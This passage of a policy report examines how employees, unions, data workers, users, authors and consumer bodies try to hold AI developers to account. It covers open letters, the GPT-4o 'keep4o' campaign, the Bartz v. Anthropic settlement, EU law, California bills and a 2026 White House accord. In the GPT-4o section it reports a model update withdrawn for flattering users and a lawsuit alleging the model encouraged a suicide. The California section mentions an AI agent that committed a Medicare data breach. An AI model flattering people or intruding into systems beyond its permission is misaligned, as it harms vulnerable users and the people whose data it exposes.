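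California's 2025 act granted part of this. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem by accident might have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws.

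*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by frontier lab employees, argued that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, which spared the employees much of the work.

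The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and thezvi thinks this wording also helped bring in people who disagreed about the risks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of the signers' doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI deliberately might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The signatures therefore show that many employees want the option of slowing down, but they don't show how many would use it.

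Signing the letter was probably safe for employees. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both companies welcomed it (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Signing was also cheaper for employees than asking only their own employer to slow down. An engineer who would lose $100,000 on her shares if only her company delayed might lose only $25,000 if its rivals delayed too and could not take its customers.

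Employees speak for the public most convincingly when they take a risk by speaking out and the public would want the same thing if it knew what they know. The 2024 letter does well on both counts, since people outside a company have good reason to want its staff free to warn them. The 2026 letter asks for something many members of the public seem to want, since 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. But signing it carried little risk, so it is weaker evidence of what the signers would do if their employer disagreed. The 2023 letter was about who should run the company, and the public had no information with which to judge that.

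The public did not choose any of the signers and cannot hold them to what they signed. The American government has not provided the tools the signers asked for. Two months later, six companies signed an accord at the White House that covers controls and audits but includes no means of slowing the industry down.

### Unions at AI companies and among data workers

A letter lapses once its signers lose interest, but a union has elected officers, income from dues and some legal protection for its members. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, admits employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and of its contractors. It formed without majority support, which let it start with a few hundred members out of more than 100,000 employees but also means that Google has no legal duty to bargain with it.

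The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 London staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected mainly to Google's dealings with the Israeli government and its decision that February to drop a promise not to build AI for weapons, so they were speaking largely for people outside the company. However, when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. American employers likewise need not bargain over many decisions about what business to be in. Even a recognised union therefore could not insist on discussing a weapons contract or a model's release, though it could defend a member whom the company punished for objecting.

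Data workers have more conventional complaints and a weaker position. In 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, mostly through outsourcing firms, met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Some had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the firm Sama, and TIME found that they earned less than $2 an hour for this work. In the United States, some of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini organised with the Alphabet Workers Union. Wired reported that their employer, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 raters in the summer of 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google said that the raters worked for GlobalLogic and that GlobalLogic was responsible for their conditions.

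Outsourcing can defeat a union even when workers are motivated to act. The raters knew each other's complaints and had reason to act, but they could bargain only with a contractor that did not make the decisions, and the company that made them could take its business elsewhere. Raters also know things the public would like to know, such as how little time they have to check a medical answer. A representative body for AI could give them their own seat, since their interests differ from those of a laboratory's engineers and the chatbot's users.

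### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have rarely organised against an AI developer, and their best-known success was the return of an older model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from ChatGPT's menu. Thousands of users protested on Reddit and X, many under the slogan "keep4o". Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring the model back for paying subscribers, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

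These users overcame rational apathy because each had a lot at stake. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o and others had become attached to it as a companion. The sudden removal of any choice also turned private complaints into a common cause. Every user could see that the model had gone, so nobody had to investigate. Subscribers could cancel as well as complain, so here the threat of exit strengthened the users' voice. Free users did not get the model back.

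The warmth that some users fought to keep in GPT-4o was close to what safety critics considered dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. More families sued in November. But many people wrote that the model had helped them through illness or loneliness. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

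OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could choose the model, however, and among them the share was probably at least ten times higher. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o had no elected leaders, so nobody could tell whether it represented most users or only those most attached to the model. A poll of a random sample of users would probably have shown that most did not mind losing it, but a representative who relied on that poll would have given no extra weight to those who minded a great deal. Following the loudest users instead would have meant defending a model that may have harmed some of them. A long transition, with human support for people who needed it, might have satisfied both users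 and critics better than restoring the model or removing it at two weeks' notice.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the lawyers who paid for it

The authors whose pirated books Anthropic had copied faced a common problem: each stood to recover too little to justify suing alone. American copyright law sets damages at no less than $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Preparing the case took lawyers' time worth $27 million at their usual rates, far more than the maximum for one book.

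Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that copyright law permits training AI on lawfully acquired books as fair use, but not keeping a library of pirated ones. He then let the piracy claims proceed as a class action. The class covered 482,460 books, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial.

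Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains to readers outside the United States that specialised law firms pay the costs of a class action themselves and collect a share of the money only if they win. This solves free-riding, because the court takes the fee out of the common fund and every claimant contributes. It also gives the lawyers a strong reason to investigate. The fee must be large enough to cover the cases they lose. A firm that wins one case in four must earn four times its usual rates on that case to earn its usual rates overall.

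The judge decides what multiple of their usual rates the lawyers receive only after the case is over. The lawyers first sought up to 25% of the fund, or $375 million, and later reduced this to 12.5%, or $187.5 million, which was 6.92 times their usual rates. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín approves historic Bartz v. Anthropic Class Action settlement* (2026) reports that Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, allowed a multiple of 3.75, or $101.6 million. That was still about $210 for each eligible book. A firm paid 6.92 times its rates could break even by winning one such case in seven, but at 3.75 times it would need to win more than one in four. Judges who cut fees therefore save money for one class but may discourage lawyers from taking a risky case for the next.

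Someone also has to monitor the lawyers, since an author who pays $210 of their bill has little reason to check it. *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records that Alsup had appointed only two firms to represent the class and learned that three others were to share the fees only when he read the lawyers' request. The revised request dropped a $75 million payment to the three, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge gives final nod to $1.5B Anthropic settlement; Lawyers' fees cut again*. Martínez-Olguín also ordered 10% of the final fee held back until the lawyers account for how the money reached the claimants.

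In the Anthropic copyright settlement, no author voted for the lawyers or the three named plaintiffs, who received $15,000 each. Class members could object or opt out. The court received 54 objections and comments after notices went to nearly 595,000 people, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That is about one in 11,000, roughly 30 times the rate in the class actions the FTC studied. The judge answered the objections by category and overruled them. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

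The class also included publishers, although only authors represented it. In an earlier opinion, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the court accepted this because both groups wanted to protect copyrights from pirates, and called the division of the proceeds mostly a side issue. It added that the lack of publishers among the representatives "might be a problem", and that any such problem would surface during the claims process. The asbestos cases had required separate lawyers where one group's gain was another's loss. Here, the settlement fixed a price for each book and left the owners to divide it.

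The lawyers proposed an equal split between author and publisher for trade and university-press books. According to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge Alsup had worried that the Authors Guild and the publishers' association would agree on a general formula regardless of individual contracts. The equal split became a default, and either side could ask for the shares in its contract instead. Textbooks had no default because their contracts vary too much. If the owners of a book cannot agree, the court appoints a neutral person, called a special master, to decide.

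This worked for most of the money but put the weaker party in each dispute at a disadvantage. Textbook authors typically receive only 10% to 15%, or $300 to $450 of a $3,000 award, according to NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout*. The novelist April Henry said HarperCollins had claimed part of a book whose rights had returned to her in 2007. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, blamed poor records rather than greed, and her organisation publicly asked publishers to give up claims on books long out of print. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the court the process put an "inherent burden on authors" compared with better-resourced publishers.

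The records support that complaint. In late 2025 the administrators had contact details for 97% of the publishers but only 66% of the authors. Notices eventually reached a rightsholder for 99.5% of the books, but a book seems to have counted even if only its publisher was notified. On 13 November 2026 the administrators notified owners of the coming payments and gave them until 20 November to dispute the amounts. Authors who missed the email that week were treated as agreeing, and those who objected had to wait for a later payment. With a few hundred dollars at stake, many would reasonably accept the publisher's figure.

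Publishers did well from a lawsuit that others had brought. Wolters Kluwer found about 20,000 of Wiley's books on the list. Even half of $3,000 per book would be $30 million, more than the lawyers' time had cost. In Olson's terms, Wiley could have been the privileged member that pays for everyone, but it didn't need to be because three authors and their lawyers had taken the risk.

The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. They cover about 70% of each award, and the rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the settlement's official website. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan said she had received hers and put it at about $2,200 a book before any split. Anthropic has until September 2027 to pay the last instalment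 but may do so sooner. It has just raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares on the stock market, more than 60 times the whole settlement.

The settlement gave authors no say over how Anthropic trains its models. It covers only past copying, requires the company to destroy the pirated files, and leaves authors free to sue over the company's later conduct or over what its models write. Lawyers could take the case because copyright law sets damages for each book without requiring proof of loss. California has a similar rule for some data breaches, which entitles each consumer to roughly $100 to $750, but it applies to a business that failed to protect the data, not to an AI developer whose agent broke in. A law that set damages in the same way for intrusions by AI agents would give lawyers a reason to look for those intrusions.

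### Consumer bodies under European law

European law relies less on lawyers seeking large fees and more on approved associations. The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum where industry, small companies, academics and civil society advise the European Commission and the member states. The Commission appoints the members, initially for two years, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum can write opinions and must publish a yearly report, but it cannot demand a developer's records or delay a model. Users, workers and citizens do not elect any of its members. A consumer association or trade union on the forum may answer to its own members, but the Commission decides which associations get a seat.

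The Act's link to the Representative Actions Directive may be more powerful. Under this 2020 law, each member state approves non-profit bodies that may sue companies on behalf of consumers. A provision in the AI Act put it on the list of laws that these bodies can enforce. An approved body can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without a mandate from the consumers concerned, and without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. This removes most of the obstacles that deter individual users from suing.

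A body that wants to act against a frontier AI developer may still face two legal obstacles. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and a developer would surely argue that a national court cannot enforce those duties at a consumer group's request. The directive protects only consumers, so a translator who lost her job to AI could not rely on it. Funding is also a constraint, because European courts usually make the loser pay the winner's costs, and an association that wins an order to stop a practice receives no share of a billion-dollar fund. It needs members, public grants or an outside funder, so it depends more on donors than the lawyers in *Bartz* did.

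### Private overseers in California

Two Californian bills would have the state approve private experts to check AI companies. The idea behind the first, SB 813, resembles the proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Under the proposal, government would instead authorise several private bodies with different methods, and a developer could choose to join one. If that body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The body would examine the whole company rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost every week.

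Competition among overseers could produce better tests, but a developer that can choose its overseer has a reason to choose a lenient one. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron exposed this weakness. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, which would depend on the government's willingness to withdraw an overseer's authority. Because the proposal also protects certified companies from lawsuits, a woman defrauded by a criminal using such a company's chatbot might no longer be able to recover her loss from the developer. The protection would not cover the Medicare breach, since OpenAI's own agent committed it and no customer was involved.

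As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The public would have chosen the overseers indirectly, by electing the attorney general, but users and workers would not have been guaranteed a seat. The bill would have given developers an incentive to accept oversight, which a purely voluntary promise does not, but it would have done so by weakening the right to sue, the one power that dispersed stakeholders used successfully against Anthropic.

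AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. A consumer group could use this process to challenge an auditor who had cleared a faulty product, though it would first have to learn what the auditor had seen. The bill does not let anyone outside the company choose the auditor.

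### The outside auditor in the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on auditors but does not license them. President Donald Trump signed it with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the four layers of checks the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test whether that monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

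The auditor checks only whether the company's own controls work as intended, not whether a model should exist or how much risk is acceptable. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by government or prescribe a method, so each company can engage its own auditor. The companies will also meet to set the standards. The auditor reports to the board's committee, and none of the four layers gives users, workers or the public a right to read the findings.

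Under the accord, all six companies are expected to undergo outside checks, including some that had not promised to before. Its text allows for the measures to become law later. The accord is voluntary for now, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) recounts that Trump called it self-policing. An auditor would need considerable courage to report that a company's best-selling model is out of control when that company hired the auditor under a voluntary agreement and can replace them.

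On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Consumers and public interest groups have no vote in it, and the president chose its leaders. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.
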